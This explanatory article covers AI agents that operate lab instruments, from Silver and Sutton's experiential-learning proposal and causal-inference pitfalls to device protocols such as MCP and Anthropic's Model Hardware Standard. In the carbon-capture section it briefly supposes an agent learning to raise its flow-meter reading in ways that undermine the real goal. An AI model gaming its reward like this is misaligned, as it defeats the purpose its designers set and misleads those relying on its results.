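# AI agents that run scientific instruments and learn from the results

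## The proposal and its basic terms

An AI agent that runs a scientific instrument is a computer program that decides what the instrument does, reads the result, and uses it to decide what to do next. The instrument may be a telescope, a set of air or water sensors, or a robotic arm that handles chemicals. Laboratories automated their equipment long before chatbots existed. More recently, researchers have connected large language models (the systems behind chatbots) to the equipment, and some of them propose that AI should learn mainly from the results of its own actions.

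The best-known version of that proposal is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). David Silver headed reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, where he helped build AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error. They mention scientific agents several times in the essay, and in one example an agent connected to instruments could monitor environmental sensors, operate a telescope remotely, or control a laboratory's robotic arm to run experiments by itself. The essay, a preprint of a chapter for an MIT Press book, is an argument about where the field should go and contains no experiments on instruments.

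The argument starts from a shortage. Language models learned from text that people wrote, good text is running out, and a discovery that nobody has made yet is not in it. An agent that acts produces new data, and the data get better as the agent does. Silver and Sutton expect four changes to follow:

- **Long streams of experience.** A chatbot answers a question and carries little into the next conversation. An experiential agent would keep adapting for months or years, and could accept a poor result now for a better one later. Their scientific case is an agent that looks for a new material, analysing observations over a long period, running simulations and suggesting experiments.
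- **Actions and observations in the world.** Instead of only exchanging text with a user, the agent would run code, operate software and, through digital interfaces, move physical equipment. The telescope belongs here.
- **Grounded rewards.** The agent's score would come from measured consequences, because a person who rates proposals in advance cannot credit a good idea that he or she fails to recognise. An agent meant to reduce global warming might take its reward from measured carbon dioxide.
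- **Planning from experience.** The agent would build a world model, meaning a model that predicts what its own actions will do, and correct that model whenever a prediction fails. A program that only imitated human reasoning would inherit human mistakes. Trained on the thought of a thousand years ago, it might explain physical events in theistic terms.

(The essay's own example for materials takes tensile strength from a *simulator*. So "grounded" in the authors' usage does not always mean that somebody broke a piece of metal.)

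The essay's main evidence comes from mathematics. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program, started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million more, while a proof-checking system checked which ones were valid. This demonstrates learning from consequences, but a proof checker is software that returns results quickly and doesn't wear out. The essay concedes that earlier game-playing programs never moved beyond simulators to open-ended real-world problems. Physics World, reporting on a later talk by Silver, also places his successes in the virtual worlds of computer science and mathematics. The essay forecasts new materials and drugs at unprecedented speed, but allows that the time physical trials take may slow AI's self-improvement. The use of this approach with scientific instruments was a proposal when the essay appeared.

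### The loop of action, observation and reward

Take a small experiment. A pump pushes two liquids through a heated tube, where they react, and a detector at the far end measures the yield, the share of the starting material that has become product. The only thing to choose is the temperature. (The reactor and its numbers are invented, here and below.)

The agent requests a temperature, the equipment carries out the run, and the agent receives the readings and a reward. Then the cycle repeats. In the standard notation of reinforcement learning, each cycle is a time step, *t*. A time step has no fixed length and could last an hour for a reactor or perhaps a minute for a telescope.

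| Symbol | Name | In the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| sₜ | state | everything that affects what happens next, from the heat inside the liquid to the condition of the pump |
| oₜ | observation | the readings that reach the agent |
| aₜ | action | the temperature that the agent requests |
| Rₜ₊₁ | reward | the yield of the run that follows |
| π | policy | the rule that turns past readings and requests into the next request |
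| Gₜ | return | the total of future rewards, with later ones counting for less |

The heater, pump and detector are all part of the environment, even if they share a cabinet with the computer. The agent controls only its request. If it requests 90 °C and the heater sticks at 70 °C, the agent has to find that out.

Its aim is to make the return as large as possible on average:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

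The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future results count relative to immediate ones. Suppose a familiar temperature yields 50% on every run, while an exploratory run would yield only 41% but lead to a temperature that yields 58% on the next two. With γ at 0.9, the discounted yields over three runs total 140.2 for exploring and 135.5 for staying at the familiar temperature. With γ at 0.2, the totals are 54.9 and 62.0. A program with a low discount factor can therefore skip an experiment that a chemist would run, even when it is working correctly.

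An agent can also be rewarded for gaining information instead of for yield. In *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) write the objective of a fully autonomous scientific agent as the same discounted sum, but replace the reward with expected information gain, which is how much each step is expected to narrow down a set of hypotheses. An agent with that objective might repeat a bad run to learn why it was bad.

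There is usually something to learn, because an instrument measures only part of the state. The reactor's thermometer sits on the wall of the tube, so it doesn't measure the temperature in the middle of the liquid. The detector measures the yield at the outlet, with some random error, and doesn't reveal a bubble in the pump. Suppose a run at 100 °C yields 52%, less than a run at 80 °C. Perhaps the product breaks down in the heat, or perhaps the pump delivered too little of one liquid. Both problems would give the same reading but require different next actions, so the policy has to use the history of readings and requests, not just the latest reading.

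The formal name for such a problem is a partially observable Markov decision process. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) applies it to self-driving laboratories, which combine automated equipment with software that chooses the next experiment. The software keeps a belief, bₜ(ω) = P(ω | Dₜ), the probability of each hypothesis ω given the data Dₜ collected so far. After each experiment, the software updates the belief using Bayes's rule. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the result under that hypothesis, then rescales the products to add up to 1.

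Suppose that in the reactor example, heat damage and a pump fault each start with a probability of 50%. The agent clears the pump and runs the reaction at 100 °C again. A yield near 52% has a probability of 0.8 if heat destroys the product and 0.2 if the pump was at fault. The detector shows 52% again, so the agent's belief in heat damage rises from 50% to 80%. The pump could still be the cause, but lowering the temperature is now a better next step than taking the pump apart.

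*Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in terms of costs and constraints as well as actions and observations. It includes these because, in real laboratories, each action is expensive, feedback is late and noisy, some settings are unsafe or impossible, and conditions drift during the work.

### Automation, optimisation and agency

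People use "autonomous laboratory" for arrangements that differ a good deal in how much the machine decides.

In plain automation, the steps are fixed in advance. For example, a script runs a reactor at 60, 80, 100 and 120 °C and saves the yields. If the 100 °C run fills the tube with tar, the script still goes on to 120 °C.

In closed-loop optimisation, software uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. This is what "self-driving laboratory" usually means, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the cycle as selecting an experiment, executing it and updating a model with the outcome. For example, after measuring yield at 60, 80 and 100 °C, the software might try 85 °C. It is an agent in the broad sense, since it acts, observes and acts again. But a person chose to vary temperature and raise yield, and the software cannot change either choice.

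An agent that sets intermediate goals has more freedom in how it carries out an instruction. Told to find the best conditions, it may decide that the 52% result looks suspicious, make ruling out a pump fault its goal for the next hour, and then return to the temperature. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) presents a system built this way. A language model sets up and supervises the optimisation, while the repetitive loop runs separately and hands control back when a result needs interpreting or the plan needs changing. In one test, the system was adjusting contact angle, the angle at which a droplet meets a surface. The measurement failed partway through, and the system identified and corrected the fault. Without that supervision, an optimiser could have kept fitting its model to bad readings. The angle fell from 71.4° to 67.8°, still outside the target of 65° ± 1°.

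People still choose the overall goals, and Wei and colleagues describe agents as pursuing subgoals within them. They also grade systems by autonomy, from a tool, to an assistant that executes one stage of the research, to a partner that conducts the whole cycle with little intervention. These grades depend heavily on who assigns them. The survey lists ChemCrow, a language model with chemistry tools, as an example of a partner. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), ChemCrow had 18 tools and carried out selected syntheses under a workflow that experts had designed, which sounds much more like an assistant.

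### Three ways to learn from a result

"The agent learned from its experiments" can mean at least three different things, and the reactor example can illustrate all of them. So far, the reactor has given yields of 41% at 60 °C, 58% at 80 °C and 52% at 100 °C.

**Changing a model's weights.** The weights are the numbers inside a model that determine its output. For example, a very simple policy might draw temperatures at random from a bell curve centred on 80 °C, with the centre as its only adjustable weight. It draws 90 °C, and the run gives 58%, about 8 points above the average of the earlier runs. A basic reinforcement-learning rule then moves the centre towards 90 °C by a step size times the 8-point surplus times the 10 °C distance from the centre. With a step size of 0.02, the centre moves 0.02 × 8 × 10 = 1.6 °C, so the next draw comes from a curve centred on 81.6 °C.

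This is deliberately slow. If the extra 8 points were detector noise, the centre still moved just as far, and it will take many more runs to average out the mistake. A larger policy could also use other readings, such as the concentration of the liquids, and apply what it learned to new mixtures, but it would have many more weights to adjust and so would need more data. AlphaProof had a hundred million proofs, while *La Agente Óptima* had only 23 experiments in a five-day flow-chemistry campaign.

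**Updating a surrogate model.** A surrogate model is a statistical approximation of the experiment that is quick to compute. It predicts the yield at untried temperatures and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The simplest version draws a parabola through the three points. Its peak lies near 85 °C, at a predicted yield of just under 59%, so 85 °C is a sensible next run. This version gives no uncertainty because the parabola fits the three points exactly, so laboratories use models that do give one. Three results were enough to suggest a temperature because the method assumes that yield changes smoothly with temperature. If the yield drops suddenly at 83 °C, both the assumption and the suggestion are wrong.

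**Keeping notes for a language model.** Here the program writes the results into a log and puts the log into the language model's context, the text that the model reads before it produces its next output. The log can hold information that a curve of yield against temperature leaves out. For example, a note might read "100 °C gave 52%, liquid came out brown, try 85 °C before going hotter." The note changes what the model proposes next, although the model's weights stay the same. *LabEvolver* (2026) uses this approach in a system for laboratory robots and describes the system as training-free. It belongs to a line of work in which agents improve through written procedures, reusable skills and reflection on past trials. The weakness is that wrong notes also influence the model's proposals. If the brown colour came from a dirty tube, the model may avoid high temperatures for as long as the note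 stays in the log.

Silver and Sutton count all of this as learning. A footnote to their essay defines a reinforcement-learning algorithm as one that adapts its behaviour from experience by any means, including updating weights and adapting in context. This definition includes the many reported laboratory systems that never change the language model's weights. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes Coscientist as combining GPT-4 with document search, code execution and laboratory automation; the model is already trained and receives the results as text. *La Agente Óptima* combines the notes with a surrogate. Its language model revises the plan, while Bayesian optimisation chooses each trial using the surrogate's predictions and uncertainties. In the flow-chemistry campaign the yield rose from 30% to 59%, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the language model's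 contribution from what the optimiser would have achieved alone.

Other groups train the controller itself. *Vision-Language Agents for Active Perception in Optics Laboratories* (2026) cites work by Rakhmatulin and colleagues that used reinforcement learning, a camera and motorised mirrors to align a laser. The task suits reinforcement learning, which needs many trials, because a mirror can be moved and reset many times in an afternoon. The paper itself examines whether a general-purpose model that reads images can rely mainly on the camera for feedback.

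The footnote is so broad that the proposal is easier to satisfy than its rhetoric suggests. A chatbot that controls a heater and keeps a log file would count as learning from experience. But the hope of going beyond human knowledge is based on AlphaProof and AlphaZero, which changed their weights over enormous numbers of trials. Success with notes or a surrogate model is weak evidence that agents can go beyond human knowledge.

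One could find out which kind of learning a laboratory has by deleting the log and restarting the program. The trained policy still samples temperatures near 81.6 °C. The surrogate can be restored by refitting it to the saved yields. The language model returns to its state before the first run and may well suggest 100 °C.

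## Telling the effect of an action from what would have happened anyway

An agent learns from what follows its actions, but much of what follows would have happened anyway. The effect of doing *a* instead of *b* is Y(a) − Y(b), the result of interest after *a* minus what that result would have been after *b*. An instrument can measure only one of these terms in a given run, because a run at 100 °C cannot also be a run at 80 °C. The agent has to estimate the other term, which is called the counterfactual.

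The effect of an action also depends on what it is compared with. In the reactor, a run at 100 °C gave a yield of 52%. The higher temperature seems to have lowered the yield by 6 percentage points compared with the run at 80 °C, but raised it by 11 compared with the run at 60 °C. These were separate runs, so some of the difference may be due to the pump working better in one than in another.

An instrument reading measures what happened after the agent's action, whether or not the action caused it. Silver and Sutton write that grounded rewards measure the effect of an agent's actions on the environment, but if the pump fails by itself, the yield and the reward both fall, whatever temperature the agent requested. A grounded reward can therefore contain almost no information about the action.

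### Seeing and doing

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, distinguishes the probability of y when we *see* x, written P(y | x), from the probability of y when we *set* x, written P(y | do(x)). Setting x overrides whatever normally determines it. For example, rain is more likely when we see a barometer fall, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't make rain more likely.

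The same difference can mislead an agent that reads old laboratory records. Suppose a technician ran the reactor 200 times, half with fresh liquid and half with old liquid. Old liquid reacts poorly, so the technician usually gave it more heat. The log shows how many runs produced a usable amount:

| Liquid | Usable runs at 60 °C | Usable runs at 80 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 72 of 90 | 9 of 10 |
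| Old | 3 of 10 | 36 of 90 |
| All runs | 75 of 100 | 45 of 100 |

Judging by the bottom row, heat does harm. But 80 °C did better with fresh liquid (90% against 80%) and with old liquid (40% against 30%). The bottom row gives P(usable | x), which mixes the effect of heat with the technician's reasons for using it. To get P(usable | do(x)), one weights each kind of liquid by how common it is:

P(usable | do(x)) = Σ P(usable | x, z) P(z), where z is the age of the liquid.

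That gives yields of 55% at 60 °C and 65% at 80 °C. The correction works only because the log includes the liquid's age and, in this invented case, nothing else influenced both the technician's choice and the yield. If the technician had judged the liquid by its smell and written nothing down, the log would not contain enough information to calculate the 10-point difference.

An agent that sets the temperature itself can avoid the problem by choosing at random. The simple policy that drew temperatures from a bell curve did this as a side effect, since its draws did not depend on the state of the liquid. A language model that reads its notes and then picks a temperature is more like the technician. It may use unusual settings only on samples that already look bad, and later attribute the bad results to those settings.

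### What each instrument can change

The sensors, telescope and robotic arm in Silver and Sutton's example give an agent very different access to causes.

Pointing a telescope at a star changes which data the agent receives but doesn't affect the star, whose light left it years ago. The agent can learn causal facts about its own observing, for instance that images get blurrier when it points low in the sky, but it can't run an experiment on why the star dims. It can still test predictions. If a planet passing in front of the star causes the dimming, and the last two dips came twelve days apart, the agent can look again twelve days after the second. A missing dip would count against the planet explanation. Astronomers have learned a great deal about causes this way, but they rely on physics to fill in for the experiments they can't do.

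An agent that runs only a sensor network mostly observes. Its air sensors might show more pollution on mornings with heavy traffic, but cold, still air also traps pollution in the morning, so the readings alone don't show how much the traffic contributes. A road closure unrelated to the weather would help, because it changes the traffic but not how the air traps pollution. The agent has to wait for such an event unless someone gives it control of something besides sensors, such as the traffic lights.

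A robotic arm can change the sample, so it can take two vials from one batch and heat only one. The difference between them estimates the effect of heating on that batch. This is the strongest evidence about causes that any of these instruments can supply. But one action can change several things at once. An hour of heating also ages the sample by an hour, so the unheated vial has to wait an hour too. The comparison can show that heat raised the yield but not why, and the result from a small vial may not hold in a factory tank.

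### Observations that disturb their object

These differences depend on what an action acts on, so the type of instrument is only a rough guide. In fluorescence microscopy, the strong light that makes a dye glow also gradually destroys it. Suppose each image removes 5% of the remaining brightness. After ten images, the sample has about 60% of its original brightness (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). An agent testing whether a drug removes a protein labelled with the dye could mistake that loss for the drug's effect. It needs a second dish that gets the same ten exposures but no drug. It also has to weigh the value of each image against the brightness lost for later ones.

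An underwater vehicle that measures water temperature also changes it, because the propeller mixes warm water from above with colder water from below. A sensor mounted on the nose, ahead of the propeller, avoids most of this on a first pass. An agent that finds an odd reading has good reason to turn the vehicle round and check it, but the sensor then measures water the propeller has already mixed. Drifting back with the motor off, or comparing the reading with a fixed sensor nearby, would be a better check.

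An agent that controls a telescope doesn't change the stars it observes, but its choice of targets can still distort its catalogue. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 stars flare, and that the agent has learned to recognise likely flarers, so it observes 80% of those that flare and 10% of the rest. Its catalogue then has 80 flaring stars and 90 quiet ones, so 47% of the catalogued stars flare, compared with 10% of all the stars. The agent's policy for choosing targets also affects anything that a later agent learns from the catalogue. If the agent recorded the probability with which it chose each star, dividing by those probabilities corrects the counts: 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100 flaring stars and 90 ÷ 0.1 = 900 quiet ones. Weighting can't correct for a kind of star that the agent never observes.

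### An agent rewarded by the carbon dioxide level

Suppose that Silver and Sutton's global-warming agent, whose reward is based on measured carbon dioxide, runs machines that remove a million tonnes of CO2 from the air in a year. That would be a considerable success, because all novel carbon removal, which excludes planting forests, amounts to at most about 2.2 million tonnes. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects fossil emissions of 38.2 billion tonnes for the year and puts novel removal at less than 30 minutes' worth of them.

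The conversion to a concentration comes from Friedlingstein, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Global Carbon Budget 2025*. One part per million (ppm) in the atmosphere corresponds to 2.124 billion tonnes of carbon, and a tonne of carbon makes 3.664 tonnes of CO2:

2.124 × 3.664 ≈ 7.8 billion tonnes of CO2 per ppm

0.001 billion ÷ 7.8 billion ≈ 0.00013 ppm

This assumes that the whole atmosphere mixes within a year, which is only roughly true. The lasting effect would be smaller, because land and ocean absorb about half of the carbon dioxide people emit and would absorb slightly less if the air contained less of it.

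The agent has to detect this change in a CO2 level that averaged 426.8 ppm worldwide in 2025, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Greenhouse gas levels once again reach record high* (2026). The longest direct record comes from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, where the Scripps Institution of Oceanography and NOAA, the US agency for oceans and atmosphere, both measure the same air. *How we measure background CO2 levels on Mauna Loa* (Tans and Thoning, 2008) estimates the accuracy by comparing independent measurements at the site; its figure, from a 2018 update, applies to an older analyser. Scripps's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Passes Another Milestone* (2025) gives both groups' averages for one month, and NOAA's *Trends in Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* gives an uncertainty for the yearly growth. The yearly rise comes from CBS News' *Greenhouse gas levels set records in 2025, U.N.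 says, expressing alarm*, and the seasonal swing from the UK Met Office's *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2026*, by Betts, Jones and colleagues.

| Quantity | Size in ppm | CO2 that would shift the whole atmosphere by as much |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's removal | 0.00013 | 1 million tonnes |
| Uncertainty of yearly growth at Mauna Loa (NOAA) | 0.11 | 0.9 billion tonnes |
| Accuracy of measurements (Tans and Thoning) | generally better than 0.2 | up to 1.6 billion tonnes |
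| Gap between the two groups, May 2025 (Scripps Institution of Oceanography) | 0.3 | 2.3 billion tonnes |
| Rise in the world average, 2024 to 2025 (CBS News) | 2.8 | 22 billion tonnes |
| Fall at Mauna Loa, May to September 2025 (Betts and colleagues) | 6.1 | 47 billion tonnes |

The largest numbers in the table are the easiest to correct for. Northern plants take up CO2 every summer, and the level rises again as leaves fall and decay. An agent rewarded for lowering the raw CO2 level would score well from June to September whatever it did. Its designers could subtract an average seasonal cycle, as NOAA does, and also the long-term rise.

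The irregular part is harder. The rise slowed from 3.6 ppm in one year to 2.8 ppm in the next, which a WMO scientist quoted by CBS News attributed to recovering land sinks and fewer fires after a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. An agent switched on at the start of 2025 would have seen growth slow by 0.8 ppm, about 6,000 times its own effect. According to NOAA, the monthly average at Mauna Loa in June 2026 was only 1.83 ppm higher than a year earlier, so the agent would have appeared even more effective.

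To correct for this, the agent needs an estimate of the level without its action. Betts and colleagues make counterfactual estimates from emissions and Pacific temperatures. They forecast a rise of 2.37 ppm for 2026, then repeated the calculation without the cooling influence of La Niña, the opposite of El Niño, and got 2.56 ppm. The method is useful for understanding the climate, but its errors are much larger than the effect of a million tonnes. For 2025, the forecast was 2.26 ppm and the observed rise was 2.68 ppm, an error of 0.42 ppm, or about 3,000 times the agent's effect.

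The pandemic provides a test with a much larger cause. When transport and energy production fell around the world in 2020, the Met Office cut its forecast of that year's rise in CO2 from 2.74 to 2.48 ppm. The observed rise was 2.52 ppm, close to the new forecast but also well within the old one's margin of ±0.57. Nobody could have told from that year's rise alone that emissions had dropped, though Betts and colleagues do find a temporary slowing in 2020 after they remove the influence of the Pacific. Estimating sources and sinks separately doesn't settle the matter either, because Friedlingstein and colleagues' estimates for 2024 fail to balance by 1.7 billion tonnes of carbon (6.2 billion tonnes of CO2).

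The essay describes a reward "based on" observations of carbon dioxide, so a designer could choose better observations than the global level. But that choice largely determines whether the reward can separate the effect of the agent's actions from what would have happened anyway, and the essay gives no method for making it.

### Controls, random choice and repetition

A control is a comparison case that shares everything except the action. A simple example is the reference gas of known concentration that NOAA runs through its carbon dioxide instrument between samples. If the instrument reads too high, it does so for both gases, and the staff can correct both readings by the same amount. The method fails if the stated concentration of the reference gas is wrong. A reactor can also have a control, such as a standard run at 80 °C every morning to check the pump. The climate forecasters have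 to calculate their control because they can't observe a second Earth where the action wasn't taken.

Randomisation deals with influences that nobody thought to record. If the vials that the arm heats are chosen at random, old liquid will turn up about equally often in the heated and unheated groups. The groups can still differ by chance, particularly when they are small.

Replication reduces the luck. For a difference *d* between two groups to stand out at twice its standard error, each group needs about

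n = 8σ² / d²

trials, where σ is the standard deviation of a single result. If reactor yields scatter by 4 points and the agent wants to detect a 6-point difference, *n* is 3.6, so four runs at each temperature will do. Now suppose the carbon agent removes a million tonnes in some years, chosen at random, and nothing in the others. The Met Office's margin for 2026 is ±0.55 ppm at two standard deviations, so σ is about 0.275. The formula then asks for some 37 million years with removal and as many without. (This treats the errors of different years as independent and each removal as affecting only its own year.) Repetition also does nothing about a fault that all the trials share. Twenty runs through the same dirty tube give a very precise wrong answer.

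An effect is usually much easier to measure near the intervention. A plant that removes a million tonnes of CO2 a year captures about 2,700 tonnes a day, and a flow meter accurate to 1% could detect a change of about 30 tonnes a day. The counterfactual is also easy to establish, because without the plant there would be no CO2 in the pipe. However, the meter measures capture, while the goal is to cool the planet. It does not count emissions from the power station that runs the plant, and an agent might learn to raise the reading in ways that undermine the goal.

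### What delay does to learning

When a result arrives late, the agent has to work out which of its earlier actions caused it, a problem known in reinforcement learning as credit assignment. Suppose an agent adjusts a process once a day and each adjustment takes 30 days to show its effect. By the time a good result appears, the agent has made 29 more adjustments. The most recent one is the easiest to credit, even though it didn't contribute to the result.

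The discount factor, γ, makes this worse. If γ is 0.9 per day, a reward 30 days away counts for only about 4% of its value (0.9³⁰), so it has little effect on which actions the agent learns to take. Raising γ toward 1 gives that reward more weight, but each action's return then also includes more of the noise from all the rewards in between.

Measuring more precisely can mean waiting even longer for a result. The University of Cambridge's analysis of the carbon dioxide record gives the growth rate in mid-2025 as 2.68 ± 0.28 ppm a year, with much less uncertainty in the ten-year average. An agent that waited for the ten-year average would get a less noisy reward, but it would have to divide the credit for that one number among ten years of decisions.

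Silver and Sutton acknowledge the problem of long delays and want the field to return to value functions, which estimate future reward from the current situation, and to learn them from long streams of experience whose outcomes are still incomplete. One established method is temporal-difference learning, in which the agent corrects an earlier prediction using a later one instead of waiting for the final result. Suppose a durability test for coatings takes 30 days, and coatings that turn cloudy on the first day usually fail. The agent can lower its estimate for a cloudy coating on day one. But it first has to learn from complete 30-day trials that cloudiness predicts failure, and if a new recipe produces harmless cloudiness, the agent will give up on good coatings early.

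When a laboratory's samples are separate, the robot can simply label each vial with the settings that produced it. When the durability result arrives a month later, the software matches it to the right action, however many others came in between. This doesn't work for carbon dioxide in the open air, because winds mix the effect of one plant's removal with everything else that happened that year.

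## Connecting a language model to an instrument

Several layers of software and electronics convert a language model's text into the electrical pulses a motor needs, and a command can fail or change meaning at any layer.

### One command and its reading

In the invented reactor's pump, a motor turns a screw that pushes the plunger of a syringe. Each step of the motor dispenses 0.1 microlitres of liquid. The agent decides to run the pump at 2 millilitres a minute.

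| Layer | What it does with the command |
|---|---|
| Language model | Writes a tool call, a short block of text in an agreed format: `set_flow`, value 2.0, unit mL/min |
| Agent program (ordinary software around the model) | Recognises the block as a command, checks that `set_flow` exists and that 2.0 is a number, and passes it on |
| Driver | Translates it into the pump's own command, say `FLO 2000`, because this manufacturer counts in microlitres |
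| Controller (a chip in the pump) | Works out that 2,000 microlitres a minute takes about 333 motor steps a second, and sends a pulse every 3 milliseconds |
| Motor | Turns one step at each pulse |

The reading travels from the instrument back to the model. A flow sensor in the tube produces a voltage, and a converter turns the voltage into a whole number from 0 to 4,095. If the number is 778 and 4,095 represents 10 millilitres a minute, the driver calculates 778 ÷ 4,095 × 10 = 1.90, then adds the unit and the time. The agent program puts the result into the model's context as a line of text.

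The pump may report 2.0, but it is often just repeating the requested rate it stored. If the tube leaks before the sensor, the stored rate is still 2.0 and only the sensor shows the loss. An agent that reads back its own setting therefore confirms only that the command arrived. A separate instrument is a better check. In *I gave Claude a laser*, a physicist describes connecting Claude, Anthropic's language model, to a power supply, a laser diode and an optical power meter. The agent sends its request to the supply, and the meter measures the light.

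### What a device description has to contain

The model can call `set_flow` only if it has a description of that function. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a common format for such descriptions. A small program called a server lists the tools it offers. Each entry has a name, a plain-language explanation and a schema (a formal list of the inputs and their types). Any compatible model can use the same server.

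Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *LAP* that a shared protocol reduces the number of separate connections needed between *n* agents and *m* instruments from *n* × *m* to *n* + *m*. The A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, has 28 devices. Five different agent programs would need 140 connections to them, or 33 pieces of software if everything used the same protocol.

A list of functions and data types isn't enough to run a pump safely, though. The number 2 could mean millilitres or microlitres, a thousandfold difference, so the description has to state the unit. It also needs limits. The pump may manage 50 millilitres a minute while the tube attached to it bursts at 10, and the manufacturer of the pump doesn't know about the tube. Someone in the laboratory has to supply that limit. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol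 Skills* (2026) argues that software at the boundary must then reject bad values, whatever the wording of the prompt. (A later section covers such safety gates.)

Readings need time stamps because liquid takes time to travel from the pump to the detector. If the two devices are connected to different computers whose clocks differ by a minute, the agent may match a yield with the wrong temperature. Faults need error codes, but a code such as "pressure high" records only what a sensor detected. The cause could be a blocked tube, a closed valve or a thick liquid.

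The agent also has to find the instrument. With SiLA 2, an open standard for laboratory instruments from 2018, each device announces itself on the local network with a typed, machine-readable list of its commands. With MCP, someone usually configures the connection by hand, according to Zhu and colleagues. SiLA 2 can also stream progress updates during a long operation. Other fields have their own conventions. Many oscilloscopes and power supplies accept the text commands of a standard called SCPI, and particle accelerators mostly use a control system called EPICS.

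Zhu and colleagues, who are promoting a rival protocol that so far exists only as a design, argue that none of this was designed for a client that chooses its actions as it goes. They write that SiLA 2 has no way to state the hazard of each operation and no structured place for the uncertainty of a result, and that MCP has no way to reserve an instrument, so two agents could send the same pump conflicting commands. An MCP schema can set a minimum and maximum for a number, and its free text can mention a unit, so they overstate the case when they write that it can't express an instrument's physical properties. But MCP lacks an agreed place for units, calibration and hazards, so each laboratory has to improvise one.

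### Why the model stays out of the fast loop

The pump's motor needs a pulse every 3 milliseconds. If a language model takes three seconds to answer, something else has to send the motor a thousand pulses in the meantime.

The delay also makes corrections go wrong. Suppose a disturbance *d* swings regularly up and down, and an agent measures it and applies an exactly opposite correction τ seconds later. What remains is d(t) − d(t − τ). For a swing that repeats *f* times a second, the size of the remainder compared with the original is

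2 |sin(π f τ)|

This is less than 1 whenever *fτ* is below 1/6, which means that the correction helps if each swing lasts more than six times the delay. With a delay of three seconds, the swings have to last longer than 18 seconds. A swing that repeats every 6 seconds gets twice as large, because by the time the correction arrives the disturbance has reversed and the two push in the same direction. (Some faster swings happen to cancel, such as one that repeats exactly every 3 seconds, but nobody can rely on that.)

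One solution is for the model to set a target and leave a fast controller to hold it. The agent requests 90 °C, and a chip reads the thermometer many times a second and adjusts the heater. The usual method is proportional–integral–derivative (PID) control, which calculates the heater power *u* from the error *e*, the gap between the target and the reading:

u = K₁e + K₂ ∫e dt + K₃ de/dt

The three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated past error and how quickly the error is changing. The constants K₁, K₂ and K₃ determine whether the temperature settles or overshoots. A language model doesn't need to adjust these constants quickly, because the controller keeps running between changes.

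The model can also write a program that makes the quick decisions. At QLab, a quantum research group at the University of Maryland, and at the Duke Quantum Center, a language-model agent wrote and ran control code for live experiments on trapped ions. The code was used to cool the ions with lasers and measure their spectra, among other things, and the system checked the commands against set limits before running them. A person can read such a program before it runs, but the model can't intervene between its steps, so the instrument will carry out a mistake in the code at full speed. Some instruments need more than two levels of control, such as the solar telescope in a later section, which has three.

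### Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard

On 27 August 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a specification that lets AI agents operate physical devices. Access is by application, and Anthropic plans to make the standard open source later. MHS began as a collaboration with the HHMI Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a blog essay, traces it to Arco Bast, a postdoctoral scientist at Janelia, who kept the state of an entire microscope rig in one shared dictionary in the computer's memory. Any program could look up a device there without going through that device's own software.

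MHS has a standard driver for each device, built from simple commands. A "read" command gets a value, such as the temperature, and a "write" command sets one. Devices also describe themselves in a common format so that agents can find them on a network. The same essay warns that a read command can be harmful. For example, the software treats taking a fluorescence image as a read, but the light bleaches the sample.

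The driver also has tags for facts that the code doesn't contain, written in ordinary language. Anthropic's example is the weight of a robotic arm, which affects how to move it safely. Such facts are often in a paper manual or known to whoever runs the machine. Users can write the tags themselves or have an agent interview them about the equipment. The driver then generates a reference file from the tags, covering what the device can measure, what can be adjusted and which safety limits apply. An agent new to the device reads this file first. AutoDNA, one of the robotic systems discussed later, also relies on device descriptions.

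Anthropic's standard lets an agent control instruments in three ways. The agent can call the driver's commands as tools through MCP, type them at the command line, or write code files that chain commands for one or more devices into a program. Such a program can run for hours or react faster than the model could. The standard isn't tied to Claude, and Jonah Cool of Anthropic told Fortune that the company wants to avoid locking scientists in to one vendor (*Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists*, 2026).

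Much of MHS resembles SiLA 2, which already has typed commands and discovery. According to *Model Hardware Standard*, a detailed summary of the launch by the technology company noze, the difference is that the MHS description is written for a language model and includes physical facts and safety limits. These additions seem sensible, but nobody has published a test in which the same agent runs the same instruments with MHS and with an older standard, so their benefit hasn't been measured.

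### What the first users report

All the results below come from Anthropic and its partners, who chose what to publish. Anthropic's post gives the headline figures, and the partners' accounts supply most of the detail.

The best-documented trial is at QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers from atoms controlled by lasers. Each laser has to stay at an exact frequency, and when vibration or a change of temperature shifts it off that frequency, someone has to "relock" it. This is harder than turning a knob back, because the laser can settle stably at a neighbouring frequency and look correctly locked. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) explains that recovery often requires sweeping a coarse control far enough to leave the wrong frequency, then easing off to catch the right one.

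QuEra gave Claude a dedicated test laser and let it experiment. According to noze, the team divided the work among four instances of Claude: one proposed an improvement, one wrote it into a script, one ran the script on the laser, and one read the log and decided what to change. The instances repeated this loop hundreds of times overnight. The resulting script reads the instruments, identifies the type of disturbance and chooses a matching recovery. It reports success only if the laser is stable and a separate measurement confirms the wavelength.

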